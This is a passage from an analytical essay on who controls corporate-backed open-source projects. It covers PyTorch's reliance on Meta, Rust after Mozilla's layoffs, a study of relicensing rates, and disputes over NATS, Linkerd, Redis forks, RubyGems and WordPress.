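Participation can grow while one company keeps the final say. Yue and Nagle report that, as of July 2024, only Meta employees could complete a merge into PyTorch's code. Meta ran its own products on the newest version of PyTorch, so the public code was technically a copy of a version inside Meta. By their account, an engineer at AMD still needed someone at Meta to merge a change, even though the foundation had owned PyTorch for nearly two years and the project's maintainers hold their positions as individuals.

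The transfer may also have weakened Nvidia's influence over PyTorch. Nvidia was the only major chipmaker whose contributions fell, although it had joined the first board. Its graphics processors were the only ones with full official support in PyTorch until March 2021. Yue and Nagle speculate that Nvidia found it easier to influence the project when one company controlled it, and had less reason to invest once more companies had a say. If they are right, the drop in contributions was a sign that PyTorch had become more independent of Nvidia.

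A foundation can also be independent with few outside contributors if it pays its own maintainers. The Linux Foundation does this for Linus Torvalds. Paying the maintainers of a project the size of PyTorch would be expensive, and the money would probably have to come from the same companies.

### Who writes and tests PyTorch now

PyTorch development is more active than ever. The PyTorch Foundation counted 4,415 commits in the second quarter of 2026, but that count doesn't show who employed the contributors. Yue and Nagle's breakdown by employer stops in 2024, so the best evidence since then is indirect.

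Companies give AI projects away partly because of the cost of testing. Every proposed change to PyTorch has to work on many combinations of chips and operating systems, which takes a lot of computing power. The PyTorch Foundation (2026) put the cost at more than $1.5 million a month, or at least $18 million a year, about seven times the Apache Software Foundation's total annual spending. Meta and Amazon's cloud business contribute the most, followed by Nvidia and AMD.

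This is a real change from when one company controlled the project, since Amazon now pays for a large part of the testing PyTorch needs. But only a few companies pay for most of it. If Meta and Amazon both stopped, the foundation would have to find most of the money elsewhere or test much less, and users would discover more of the bugs themselves. PyTorch's technical council has two working groups trying to reduce the cost and share it among more companies. The council's chair works for Lightning AI, a much smaller company than any of the main contributors.

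Meta also supplies newer parts of the foundation's software, such as Helion. In December 2025, before Helion joined the foundation, the PyTorch Foundation (2025) held a public question-and-answer session with four Helion developers, all from Meta. Meta later donated Helion to the foundation, but a change of ownership doesn't by itself create experts at other companies.

Meta still appears to be PyTorch's most important contributor, although its share of the code could have fallen a good deal since 2024. The foundation could settle the question by publishing the number of commits from each employer every quarter. This would take little work, and users would learn more from it about the risk of losing a sponsor than from another list of members.

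### When Mozilla left Rust

Nobody has seen what happens to PyTorch without Meta, but the programming language Rust abruptly lost its main sponsor, Mozilla. A Mozilla employee had started Rust as a personal project in 2006, and the company began paying a team to develop it in 2009. On 11 August 2020, when Rust had no foundation of its own, Mozilla laid off many of the people who worked on it.

*Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (Németh and Wachs, 2025) studied nearly 30,000 developers and 40,000 projects that used Rust between 2015 and 2022. Most of the projects were libraries, which are packages of reusable code. To measure the effect of the layoffs, the researchers worked out how fast weekly activity had been growing since January 2019, allowing for seasonal dips such as Christmas. They then checked whether activity jumped or its growth changed when Mozilla left.

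Weekly commits immediately fell 9 percent below the trend. Growth also slowed from about 0.9 percent a week to about 0.3 percent, so after 20 weeks commits were roughly a fifth below the old trend.

The drop is much too large for the missing Mozilla employees to explain. Németh and Wachs identified 92 Mozilla developers who had made 1.1 percent of commits in the first half of 2020. If all of them had stopped forever, activity would have fallen by about 1 percent. Contributions from people with Mozilla connections fell by almost half at first but returned to their trend within 20 weeks. This was probably because many of these people found other jobs using Rust.

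Németh and Wachs mapped which developers had contributed to the same projects and found that declines lasted longer among those who had never worked with anyone from Mozilla. Direct collaborators of Mozilla's staff stayed closest to their previous trend, while people at least three steps away in the network fell furthest behind. Whether people contributed mostly during office hours or in their spare time made no clear difference.

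Few developers seem to have left Rust because of the layoffs, and developers didn't abandon significantly more projects than expected. But 20 weeks later, the numbers of new developers and new projects were both more than 20 percent below trend. Németh and Wachs think Mozilla's support had signalled that Rust was good and would last. Losing a respected company's support gave newcomers more reason to worry than it gave people who already knew Rust well enough to judge it for themselves.

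The estimate depends on an assumption about what would have happened if Mozilla had stayed. Németh and Wachs compared Rust with its own past rather than with another language, and 2020 was an unusual year because the pandemic changed how much time people spent at their computers. Growth of 0.9 percent a week would multiply activity by about ten in five years, so Rust's growth had to slow eventually. But neither the pandemic nor an eventual slowdown would easily explain why activity broke from its trend in the week of the layoffs, or why people far from Mozilla fell behind more than those close to it.

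The pattern makes it hard for a foundation to tell how badly a sponsor's departure has hurt it. Existing contributors may continue for months, and the foundation's accounts may look fine if the sponsor paid its engineers directly. The damage would show up mainly as fewer new projects and contributors.

Rust survived because other companies needed it. By February 2021 Amazon, Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Mozilla had announced the Rust Foundation, which would manage the language's trademarks and domains. The foundation may have helped restore confidence, but the main analysis ends that month, too early to tell whether it did. Rust had a large community and companies willing to hire its developers before it had a foundation.

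If Rust had already had a foundation, Mozilla's departure could have been less alarming. The foundation would have held Rust's name from the start, and users would have known that someone could publish the next release. But it couldn't have hired Mozilla's whole team unless it had plenty of money or another company paid.

### When companies leave all the time

OpenStack, a set of programs for running cloud services, has had a foundation (now called the OpenInfra Foundation) and many corporate contributors for much longer than PyTorch has. Németh and Wachs cite research by Yuxia Zhang and colleagues that found companies wrote more than 90 percent of the code in an average version of OpenStack. More than half the companies that joined at one version later withdrew.

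OpenStack has survived these departures, partly because companies contribute very different amounts. In related research that Osborne cites, about 10 percent of the companies made 80 percent of the commits.

A foundation's project can suffer more from losing two large contributors than from losing almost half of its contributing companies. Suppose 100 companies contribute to a project, with the ten largest making 8 percent of the commits each and the other 90 making about 0.2 percent each. The project would lose 10 percent of its commits if 45 of the smaller companies left, but 16 percent if just two of the largest did.

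The number of members is therefore a poor guide to whether a foundation could survive its funders' departure. The AAIF's 305 members include companies whose business is building agents and others that may never contribute code. A foundation also doesn't guarantee that work will spread beyond the founding company over time. IBM set up the Eclipse Foundation for its programming tools and, according to research cited by Osborne and colleagues, continued to dominate Eclipse projects long afterwards.

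PyTorch's development is much more concentrated than OpenStack's. If Meta still makes 70 percent of the commits and stopped tomorrow, everyone else would have to do more than three times as much to make up for it, and cover Meta's share of the testing costs. Mozilla's 1.1 percent measures contributions to the libraries around Rust, and its team did more on the language itself, so comparing the two percentages isn't fair. Even so, losing Meta would probably hurt PyTorch much more than losing Mozilla hurt Rust.

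PyTorch would also have much richer rescuers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD all sell products that depend on it, and they would have good reason to hire Meta's PyTorch engineers within days. The foundation would still own the name and could keep publishing releases during the handover. But the engineers' new employers would decide how many of them kept working on PyTorch, and on which parts.

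## How often companies take projects back

A company that stays with a shared project can harm it too, by taking back control. Companies usually do this by relicensing, which means changing the licence of future versions to restrict commercial use. Businesses that have built products on the software must then pay, stay on an old version or switch to a fork. Economic theory predicts that foundation-owned projects will be relicensed less often. They are, but the size of the difference is less certain than the best available count suggests.

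### A catalogue of 105 projects

*Why Memory Components Fail* (Dmitrenko, 2026) examines 105 projects that companies use to store data, run cloud software or build AI systems. The title refers to the memory of AI agents, which often depends on databases like those in the study. In April 2026, for example, the popular memory tool Mem0 dropped support for graph databases from its open-source version. Users could stay on the old version, do without the feature or move to Mem0's hosted service.

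Most of the projects came from three lists: a ranking of the 50 most popular databases, a survey of data-engineering tools, and the more mature projects of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts Kubernetes. Dmitrenko added six others by hand, then searched for "adverse events" between January 2018 and May 2026.

Adverse events include relicensing, moving features from the free version to a paid one, discontinuing the free version, and abandoning the code when nobody else maintains it. A takeover also counts if the buyer cuts back the free version within 18 months. Dmitrenko excludes failed attempts but includes events that the company later reverses.

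Twenty-five projects had at least one adverse event:

| Who controls the project | Main funding | Projects | Projects with an event | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Venture capital | 50 | 23 | 46% |
| One company | Other | 11 | 0 | 0% |
| Foundation | One venture-backed company does the work | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Foundation | Other | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Volunteers | Other | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Overall, events occurred in 23 of the 61 single-vendor projects (38 percent) and 2 of the 43 foundation projects (5 percent). Dmitrenko's headline comparison is between venture-backed single-vendor projects (46 percent) and foundation projects funded outside venture capital (2.5 percent), a ratio of about 18 to 1.

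### Why "eighteen times" is too precise

The ratio depends on a single event among the 40 foundation projects. A second event would halve it to about nine, and with no events it would be infinite. The one event appears to be the fallout from the 2019 merger of Cloudera and Hortonworks, which sold software built on Apache projects. Whether it belongs in the count is debatable, because it involved no change of licence. If the 40 projects were a random sample, one event would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.1 to 13 percent. Even 13 percent is far below 46 percent, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

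The bigger problem is that the groups in the headline comparison differ in both ownership and funding. Venture capitalists expect large returns within a few years, which gives a company a strong reason to start charging for its software. None of the 11 single-vendor projects without venture capital had an event, so among projects without it, foundations did no better than companies. Among venture-backed projects, the foundation group has only three members. If each had a 46 percent chance of an event, we would still see one event or none more than half the time. So we can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from foundations rather than investors.

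Foundations look better if we count only licence changes. Fifteen of the 61 single-vendor projects were relicensed, compared with none of the 43 foundation projects. At the single-vendor rate, we would expect ten or eleven foundation projects to have been relicensed, so chance can't plausibly explain why none were.

The choice of projects could explain some of it. MongoDB stayed on the list of popular databases after it changed its licence, but a project that left the CNCF to change its licence would disappear from the CNCF's list. Dmitrenko might then have classified it as a single-vendor project or missed it. But a company that succeeded in taking its project back would probably have attracted a lot of attention, so few cases are likely to be missing.

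Abandoned projects are a larger gap. The *CNCF Project Moving Levels Status Report* counts 13 projects that the CNCF archived in 2025 alone. If all 13 had been in the sample and met the definition of an adverse event, the foundation rate would have risen from 5 to 27 percent. That is an extreme case, because some may have been too small to qualify or may have had good replacements.

Foundations promise to keep projects open but don't guarantee that they will survive, and young projects often fail. Ashok, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Ecosystem Modeling of OSS Project Sustainability*, identified 329 projects that had entered Apache's programme for new projects, of which 69 had retired. At the Eclipse Foundation, 183 of 511 had retired, almost as many as had graduated. Few of these retirements are likely to be cases of a company taking a project back, and projects sometimes retire because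 they have done their job.

Companies also decide which projects to donate. A company that expects to need licence fees will probably keep its software, so foundations may attract projects that were never likely to be relicensed. LinkedIn gave Kafka, a system for handling streams of data, to Apache in 2011. Kafka's creators founded a company called Confluent, which in 2018 put a restrictive licence on some Kafka tools it had kept rather than donated. It couldn't do the same to Kafka itself because Apache owned it.

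To separate these explanations, we need a company that donated a project and then changed its mind.

### The fight over NATS

Synadia is a venture-backed start-up that develops NATS, software for passing messages between programs. It donated NATS to the CNCF in 2018. In March 2025 its lawyers demanded that the CNCF hand over the project's web domain and code repository within two weeks. Synadia planned to leave the foundation and release future versions of the NATS server under the Business Source License, which lets people read the code but restricts commercial use. Each version becomes open source within four years.

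The CNCF refused, and made the dispute public on 24 April. It controlled the domain and the repository, but Synadia still held the trademark registrations. The CNCF's charter requires projects to transfer their trademarks to the Linux Foundation. Synadia's chief executive, Derek Collison, had promised in writing to do so, according to the CNCF's *Protecting NATS and the integrity of open source* (2025). Major League Baseball then objected to the name, because "Nats" is the nickname of the Washington Nationals. After the dispute with the league ended, the CNCF paid Synadia $10,000 towards its legal costs, but Synadia never transferred the trademarks.

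Runtime's *How Synadia's attempt to exit the CNCF by holding a trademark hostage* reported that the CNCF took about five years to realise it didn't own the NATS trademark. Chris Aniszczyk, the foundation's chief technology officer, said it had assumed that members would follow the rules. Collison said Synadia had thought it didn't have to transfer the trademark until NATS reached the CNCF's highest maturity level.

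In *Looking Ahead with Clarity and Purpose for NATS.io*, Collison (2025) estimated that Synadia and its predecessor had funded about 97 percent of contributions to the NATS server. He complained, reasonably, that some organisations stopped paying once the software was stable and well documented, even though they relied on it heavily. The CNCF had said a day earlier that more than 700 other organisations had contributed. Both claims could be true, since those organisations could each have contributed very little.

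The CNCF asked the US Patent and Trademark Office to cancel Synadia's registrations and appealed for new maintainers. Within a week of the public statement, the two sides had settled. The terms that CNCF (2025) announced on 1 May were mostly a victory for the foundation:

| What was at stake | During the dispute | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Trademark registrations | Synadia | Linux Foundation |
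| Domain and code repository | CNCF | CNCF |
| Licence for NATS | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| A restricted version of the server | Synadia wanted to call it NATS | Synadia may make one under another name |

Synadia gave up its trademark registrations in the settlement and got little in return beyond an end to the dispute. It could keep contributing to NATS and selling products based on it, but it already had those rights. The CNCF had also told Synadia before the settlement that it was free to fork the project under a new name.

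The CNCF's charter gave the foundation a strong claim to the trademark, but the foundation hadn't obtained it. The CNCF did have the domain and the repository, so Synadia couldn't simply replace the official version. No court ruled on the trademark, and Collison told Runtime that Synadia was backing down because the damage and "ugliness" weren't worth it. Dmitrenko overstates how well the system worked by crediting the charter with blocking the change and saying the Linux Foundation had kept control of the name.

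The Apache licence always allowed Synadia to build a restricted product from the code. The foundation could stop it from using the NATS name, which seems to have mattered a great deal. Two weeks after the settlement, Collison wrote in *Synadia and the NATS project* that the company "had been considering" a fork, and described plans to sell security, monitoring and management tools for NATS instead. A year later, Synadia was still promoting new releases of the open-source version.

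The NATS dispute is good evidence that a foundation can enforce a decision against the company that writes most of a project's code. It is much weaker evidence that a foundation can defy its largest funders, because most of the CNCF's hundreds of members, which include the biggest cloud companies, had nothing to gain from helping Synadia.

### Linkerd stays open, with a paid stable version

Linkerd's developers found a way to charge for a CNCF project without changing its licence. Linkerd encrypts and monitors traffic between the parts of a large application. Buoyant, another venture-backed start-up, created it and donated it to the CNCF in 2017.

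The project used to publish two kinds of ready-to-install releases. "Edge" releases came out every week or two and contained all the latest changes. "Stable" releases contained only selected changes, mostly bug fixes, which developers adapted to work with older versions. Many businesses prefer stable releases because updates are less likely to break something.

In February 2024, Linkerd (2024) announced that the open-source project would stop producing stable releases and leave them to commercial vendors. One of them, Buoyant, began selling its own. According to TechTarget's *Linkerd paywall prompts online debate, CNCF TOC review*, companies with more than 50 employees would have to pay Buoyant $2,000 for each cluster, a group of servers managed together. Smaller companies could use Buoyant's releases for free.

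In *Some clarifications and updates on the Linkerd 2.15 stable release announcement* (2024), William Morgan, Buoyant's chief executive, was open about the commercial motive for dropping stable releases. He wrote that huge companies had relied on them for years with no reason to pay for the work, and that dropping them would free up engineers to improve Linkerd. All new code, including security fixes, would stay in the public repository under the Apache licence.

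Aniszczyk said the move didn't break any CNCF rules, because most open-source projects and foundations don't require anyone to provide finished builds. He was right about the rules, but users had reason to feel misled, because they had chosen software from a neutral foundation and now had to buy the version they were used to from one company.

Anyone could legally make a stable version of Linkerd from the public code, but people outside Buoyant who knew how were hard to find. Every maintainer worked for Buoyant, whose developers had made more than 40,000 commits. Independent contributors, the next largest group, had made 136.

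The CNCF normally requires its most mature projects to give people from at least two organisations authority over the code, but it had made an exception for Linkerd. Linkerd promised a steering committee of users that would meet every quarter and mediate disputes. In the public review thread *Health of Linkerd project* (dims, 2024), a Linkerd user pointed out that the committee's last published meeting was in 2021, two days after the project reached the top level. The committee was the main check on Buoyant, and it had apparently stopped meeting before anyone needed it.

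In March 2024, the CNCF's technical committee met privately with Morgan and a Linkerd maintainer. It recommended reviewing the project's governance and giving a formal role to Morgan, who was leading Linkerd but wasn't one of its listed maintainers. It didn't ask Buoyant to bring back free stable releases. By August, Linkerd's steering committee had started meeting again, and the CNCF's technical committee was satisfied with the progress.

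Buoyant's plan may well have been good for the software. Eight months after the announcement, Linkerd's *Towards a Sustainable Service Mesh* (2024) reported that Buoyant was adding two maintainers and that the project had finished several long-delayed features. That is the project's own assessment, but a well-funded Linkerd with paid stable releases could be better for users than a free one that nobody can afford to maintain. The article also warned that the CNCF "does not step in to rescue dying projects", citing Open Service Mesh, a CNCF project that shut down after Microsoft moved its maintainers to other work.

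The new arrangement has lasted. Buoyant (2026) published another stable release of its commercial version on 3 November 2026. Six days later, the CNCF and Buoyant were due to premiere a documentary celebrating Linkerd's first decade (CNCF, *The Linkerd Story*, 2026), so the CNCF evidently doesn't regard what Buoyant did as a betrayal.

The foundation's power over a company therefore depends on what the company tries to do:

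| What the company does | Can the foundation stop it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the licence and keeps the name | Usually, if it controls the project's name, domain and repository | NATS |
| Develops its own version under a new name | No | Grafana's Mimir, a fork of the CNCF's Cortex |
| Sells extra tools for the project | No | Synadia's security products |
| Stops publishing stable releases | Not under the CNCF's rules in 2024 | Linkerd |
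| Moves its maintainers to other work | No | Open Service Mesh |

NATS arguably belongs in the same small group as Linkerd under Dmitrenko's definition, since a single venture-backed company did most of the work on each project. Moving it there would make the group's rate one in four and barely change the rate for other foundation projects. The group would then include one case where the foundation won and one where it had no rule to enforce.

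### Giving forks a home

A foundation can also help when a company relicenses software it never donated. Redis is a database that keeps data in memory so that programs can retrieve it quickly. On 20 March 2024 the company behind it replaced its open-source licence with two restrictive ones. Eight days later the Linux Foundation (2024) announced Valkey, a fork that would continue from the last open version under the old licence. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Oracle, Ericsson and Snap backed the fork.

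Amazon and Google both sold hosted versions of Redis, so they had a clear reason to pay for an alternative. The Linux Foundation could own the fork's name, so neither company had to depend on a fork that the other controlled. They also didn't have to create a new organisation while their customers waited.

*The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024) counted 29 people from 10 companies who made at least five commits to Valkey in its first six months. Eighteen of the 29 had previously worked on Redis. Amazon had the most contributors. After a year, the Linux Foundation's *Forking Ahead* reported nearly 50 contributing companies.

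Terraform, a tool for setting up and managing servers, followed a similar course. HashiCorp moved it to the Business Source License in August 2023, and a fork now called OpenTofu appeared within weeks and joined the Linux Foundation. Its main backers were smaller companies, including Spacelift, env0, Scalr, Gruntwork and Harness. Several sold services built around Terraform that the new licence threatened, and they paid engineers to work on the fork. A foundation can therefore help small companies defend themselves against a larger one if they can afford developers.

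Amazon's earlier fork of the search engine Elasticsearch shows that a fork without a foundation can depend heavily on one company. After Elastic relicensed Elasticsearch in early 2021, Amazon launched and owned a fork called OpenSearch. *Forked Communities*, by Walli, Foster and colleagues, shows that seven Amazon employees made more than 80 percent of the changes in OpenSearch's first year, measured by lines of code added and deleted, while two outsiders made less than 7 percent. OpenSearch later moved to the Linux Foundation too.

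Neutral ownership probably helped Valkey attract more companies, but Valkey could also recruit people at other companies who already knew Redis. Elastic's employees had written more than 96 percent of the changes to Elasticsearch in the year before its licence changed, so few Elasticsearch experts worked elsewhere.

Forks may also lead companies to return to open-source licences. Elastic added one in August 2024, and Redis did the same in May 2025, a little over a year after Valkey appeared. Both had other reasons to want developers back, and Dmitrenko doesn't list Terraform among the reversals. But a company considering a restrictive licence now has to expect that competitors may have a working replacement within weeks.

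These forks protected ordinary users as well as the companies that paid for them. They also fit the prediction that foundations will act against one company when other companies want them to. The licence changes were largely aimed at competitors, who then provided the engineers for the forks.

Foundations are good at preventing one company from changing a project's licence, but much weaker when that company employs all the maintainers. Linkerd's users had the same legal right to fork as Redis's users, but hardly anyone outside Buoyant had the experience to run a fork. Among AI projects, Milvus, a database for finding similar text or images, has a comparable weakness. It belongs to a foundation, but Dmitrenko identifies the venture-backed company Zilliz as its sole steward. Milvus had no adverse event in the period covered.

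Adding a few maintainers from other companies might not be enough. During the argument over Linkerd, a defender of the CNCF networking project Cilium said that it had committers from six companies and a cap on each company's votes. A critic replied that 42 of its 49 committers worked for one company, Isovalent. When TechTarget reported on Linkerd in 2024, the CNCF was considering a tougher target for its most mature projects, under which each company would make less than 40 percent of the contributions. PyTorch isn't part of the CNCF, but it would have missed that target, because Meta's employees made more than 70 percent of its commits in the years Yue and Nagle studied.

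## Disputes between foundations, funders and maintainers

In the NATS dispute, a charter specified who should own the project's name. Three other disputes were less clear-cut because the rules were missing or the people in charge could interpret them as they liked.

### Ruby Central locks out its maintainers

Ruby programmers share code in packages called gems. They download most gems from a registry, RubyGems.org, using two programs, RubyGems and Bundler. The registry does for Ruby what the Python Package Index does for Python, the language most AI software depends on. Ruby Central, a charity founded in 2001 to run conferences, pays for the registry. In 2021 Ruby Central merged with Ruby Together, a group that raised money for maintainers.

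According to *The RubyGems.org takeover* (Brockmeier, 2025), the merger agreement did not give Ruby Central control of the two programs. Their code was on GitHub, where five people held the top administrator accounts. Marty Haught, Ruby Central's director of open source, was not one of them. Someone had once held an account on Ruby Central's behalf, but André Arko, the lead maintainer, removed it in February 2025. The same part of GitHub also held private files for running the registry, and members of certain teams there had access to the registry's servers.

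The main events of 2025 come mostly from access logs and internal messages that Schneeman (2026) published in *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* on Ruby Central's behalf:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 June | Arko resigns as a paid adviser to Ruby Central but keeps his paid on-call work |
| 1 August | The board hears that a sponsor has withdrawn $250,000 |
| 25 August | Arko announces rv, a tool that could one day replace RubyGems and Bundler |
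| 26 August | Haught writes that he was already planning to speed up Arko's removal |
| 10 September | Hiroshi Shibata, an administrator, gives Haught an account and reduces three maintainers' access at his request |
| 16 September | Shibata restores their access, but Haught keeps his account |
| 18 September | The board votes to remove Arko and a colleague, and Haught removes four people |
| 17 October | Ruby's core developers take over RubyGems and Bundler |

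On 18 September, Haught mistakenly removed some people from the GitHub organisation when he meant only to reduce their access, and he could undo this only by inviting them back. One of the four people removed was David Rodríguez, Bundler's most prolific contributor. Ruby Central wanted to keep him, but he refused to return. Within a week six maintainers had gone, including one who removed himself in protest.

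### Did a funder ask for it?

Sidekiq withdrew its sponsorship because its founder, Mike Perham, objected to Ruby Central's choice of David Heinemeier Hansson as a conference speaker. Hansson created Ruby on Rails, the best-known software written in Ruby, and many Ruby developers dislike his politics. Arko had resigned over the same invitation. Ruby Central kept Hansson as a speaker and lost funding equal to about 18 percent of its $1.4 million open-source budget for the year.

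Unlike the government grant that the Python Software Foundation turned down, Sidekiq's money was already in the forecast. Losing it made Ruby Central more vulnerable to its other sponsors. The most important was Shopify, an e-commerce company that runs one of the world's largest Ruby applications. It had promised $1 million over four years, an average of $250,000 a year, which was the same amount that Sidekiq withdrew.

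In *Shopify, pulling strings at Ruby Central, forces Bundler and RubyGems takeover*, Drapper alleged that Shopify threatened to stop funding Ruby Central unless it took control of the code and kept Arko out. Drapper, who worked for Shopify until 2022, spoke to about a dozen people involved, some of them anonymously. One source described a meeting at the Rails World conference in early September, where Ruby Central was supposedly offered long-term support if certain maintainers were removed.

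The best evidence for the allegation comes from Freedom Dumlao, a Ruby Central board member who voted for the removals. He wrote that Ruby Central had to put controls in place by a deadline "or lose the funding" that kept its services running, and that the board had less than 24 hours left. He didn't name a sponsor. Arko told Brockmeier that someone had told him directly that corporate sponsorship depended on forcing him out.

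Ruby Central denies all this. In its *Source of Truth Update* (2025), it described the deadline as internal and said sponsors were briefed but "not involved in any decisions or deadlines." That is hard to reconcile with Dumlao's account. Jean Boussier, who had recently left Shopify after frequent friction with its chief executive, also doubted the allegation. Two former colleagues had assured him that Shopify never threatened to withdraw its money.

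The internal messages suggest that a demand at Rails World was not the only cause of the removals. Haught wrote about removing Arko nine days before the conference, and members of Ruby Central's open-source committee agreed with him. Schneeman interviewed five people who attended the meeting and concluded that the outcome would have been the same without it. He joined the committee after the removals, so he wasn't defending his own decisions, but he was investigating an organisation he belonged to.

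But Drapper's sources also described pressure from Shopify before the conference, and the date of Haught's message doesn't rule that out. Schneeman explains convincingly why Ruby Central wanted Arko to leave, but not why a board member thought the funding would disappear within a day.

My reading of the conflicting accounts is not a safe basis for judging Shopify, because neither Drapper nor Brockmeier produced a document in which the company set such a condition.

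Ruby Central probably had its own reasons for removing Arko, and fear for its funding probably made the board act faster and more broadly than it needed to.

Shopify may not have needed to threaten anyone, because one of its employees, Ufuk Kayserilioglu, sat on both Ruby Central's board and its open-source committee. *Shopify at RubyConf 2023* (2024), a post on the company's engineering blog, had welcomed his appointment as "an important step in our ongoing collaboration". Hours after the vote, Shibata gave him an administrator account, and he removed more people from the project's teams, most of whom had been inactive for years. He may have acted purely for Ruby Central, but anyone in his position would have known what Shopify thought without a formal demand.

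### The security explanation

Ruby Central's public reason was security. In *Strengthening the Stewardship of RubyGems and Bundler* (2025), it said it had a duty to protect the software supply chain, the route code takes from its authors to its users.

Ruby Central had good reason to worry about who could access its servers. It had no written procedure for removing someone's access, and it did not have legal agreements with everyone who ran the registry. Arko had also offered to do his on-call work without pay in exchange for the registry's access logs, which contained users' IP addresses. He later said he wanted information only about companies. A committee member feared losing control of personal data, and Haught thought the deal wasn't worth the risk to Ruby Central's reputation.

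None of this required Ruby Central to take over the code. Arko pointed out that it could have forked the programs and run its own copies. Ruby Central replied that a fork couldn't have been the official, secure source while other people could still publish the originals. This weakness of forks, described earlier, applied even to the organisation that ran the registry.

The way Ruby Central carried out the removals also undermines its explanation. About two weeks later, Arko found that he still had the highest level of access to the registry's Amazon cloud account because nobody had changed the shared passwords. Ruby Central's board admitted in 2026 that it should have involved the maintainers and the wider community. An independent security audit was inconclusive because important logs no longer existed.

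The maintainers had no way to appeal. On 14 September one of them, Martin Emde, proposed rules under which the project would vote on removals. Haught called the proposal "a great start" on 18 September, the day he carried out the board's decision. Ruby Central's directors choose their own successors, and the board has never published its minutes.

### Who looks after Ruby's packages now

The dispute left the code and the registry with different owners. Ruby's core team, led by the language's creator, Yukihiro Matsumoto, has the repositories for RubyGems and Bundler. Cureton said in *Ruby Central Statement on RubyGems & Bundler* that Ruby Central would continue to own and run the registry and would share management of the two programs. Three of the removed maintainers told Brockmeier that nobody had consulted them about the transfer.

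In *What's New in RubyGems/Bundler 4.1*, Shibata (2026) announced major improvements in November 2026, including a setting that delays installing a new release for several days so that people have time to notice malicious code. Shibata made the first access changes in September 2025 and is still a maintainer, so control passed to people who had kept their accounts.

The removed maintainers set up a rival registry, gem.coop. It copies every gem from RubyGems.org and now lets people publish their own, but it still depends on the original registry for most of what it offers. Arko also claims to own the Bundler name. In *Ruby Central's Destructive Legacy* (2026), he wrote that Ruby Central was still threatening to sue him at the end of July 2026 and would stop only if he dropped his claims.

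Ruby Central enforced its decision, but in 2026 it announced that it was in "real financial jeopardy" and had parted with its executive director and chief financial officer. Removing the maintainers did not secure the charity's finances, if that was the board's aim.

Shopify has since joined the Ruby Alliance, a group of companies that give Ruby Central money and engineers' time. Ruby Central had promised in its *Ruby Shield Update* (2023) that Shopify would have no additional influence over its decisions. The alliance openly offers its members' developers a chance to "help shape priorities". Arko noted that two other members, Gusto and Thoughtbot, employed two of Ruby Central's five directors. Sponsors now have a more formal role in Ruby Central than they did before the dispute.

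### WordPress and the licence that came back

WordPress is open-source software that runs roughly four in ten websites. Matt Mullenweg, who co-founded it, leads both the non-profit WordPress Foundation and Automattic, a company that sells WordPress hosting. He also controls WordPress.org, the site where users get updates and add-ons called plugins.

Automattic announced in 2010 that it had given the WordPress trademark to the WordPress Foundation. The foundation also granted Automattic an exclusive, permanent and royalty-free licence to use the name commercially and to let other companies use it. The charity therefore formally owns the name, but Automattic decides who else may pay to use it commercially. Even an entirely new board couldn't simply take those rights back.

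This arrangement mattered little to most people until September 2024, when Mullenweg called WP Engine, a rival hosting company, a "cancer to WordPress". He complained that the company made money from the project and gave little back. Automattic wanted 8 percent of WP Engine's revenue. *Automattic vs. WP Engine* (Tsai, 2024) reproduces a letter in which WP Engine alleged that Automattic's finance chief had promised to "go to war" if it didn't pay.

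WP Engine sued in October 2024 after Mullenweg blocked its access to WordPress.org. WordPress.org then took over the listing of one of WP Engine's most popular plugins. Hansson said this was as if the operators of RubyGems.org had seized the Rails gems from their developers. A year later, he praised Ruby Central for taking control of RubyGems and Bundler.

In December 2024 a federal judge, rather than the foundation, stopped Mullenweg by ordering him to restore WP Engine's access. In the order, quoted in Tech.co's *Judge Tells WordPress to Quit Interfering With WP Engine*, the judge found that his "conduct is designed to induce breach or disruption".

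In October 2025 the foundation joined Automattic and its subsidiary WooCommerce in countersuing WP Engine over trademarks. This may be proper, since trademark owners have to defend their names. But the foundation has no employees, and the same man leads both it and the company that benefits most from its licence, so it would be very hard to show that the foundation made the decision independently.

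WP Engine's lawyers want to dissolve the WordPress Foundation, according to webhosting.today's *WP Engine Counsel Seeks WordPress Foundation Dissolution as WordCamp Europe Opens* (2026). WP Engine also claims that Automattic never transferred the WordPress trademark to the foundation in 2010, as HostingAdvice reported in *WP Engine Says Automattic Never Transferred the WordPress Trademark to Its Nonprofit*. If a court agreed, the foundation would not own its most important asset.

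In September 2026 the judge in the case let WP Engine's antitrust claims continue but also ruled for Automattic on several points (Montti, 2026, *Automattic & Matt Mullenweg Fail To Dismiss WP Engine Antitrust Claims*). *Judge Says He's Leaning Toward Denying WP Engine's Bid to Sanction Automattic* (2026) reported that in October a judge was leaning against sanctioning Automattic over disappearing messages. As of June, the jury trial was due to begin in September 2027.

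Automattic's board removed Mullenweg as chief executive for three days in September 2026. Dina (2026), in *Automattic says Mullenweg is CEO again after three days*, reported that the company explained neither his leave nor his return. The board's decision temporarily separated the leadership of Automattic from that of the foundation, which nothing in the foundation's own structure had done in 16 years.

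The WordPress Foundation fails the first test of independence more clearly than Ruby Central does. Ruby Central's directors could at least have voted against Shopify, but the WordPress Foundation would have to defy its own leader to oppose Automattic. Its trademark gives it little power to enforce a decision against the company, because it has already licensed away the commercially important rights.

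### A definition without a trademark

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) controls much less than either of them. It publishes definitions, but it couldn't register "open source" as a trademark because the term was too descriptive. Companies follow its definitions only if they want to or if customers insist.

On 28 October 2024 the OSI published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. For an AI system to qualify, its developer must let anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose, and must release the model's weights and the code used to train and run it. The developer doesn't have to release all the training data, but must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system, and must list any data that others can download or buy.

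The OSI argued that some useful data, such as medical records, can't legally be shared. Critics replied that people can't fully study or rebuild a model without its training data. Some suspected that the OSI had been lenient with the industry because its sponsors included Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

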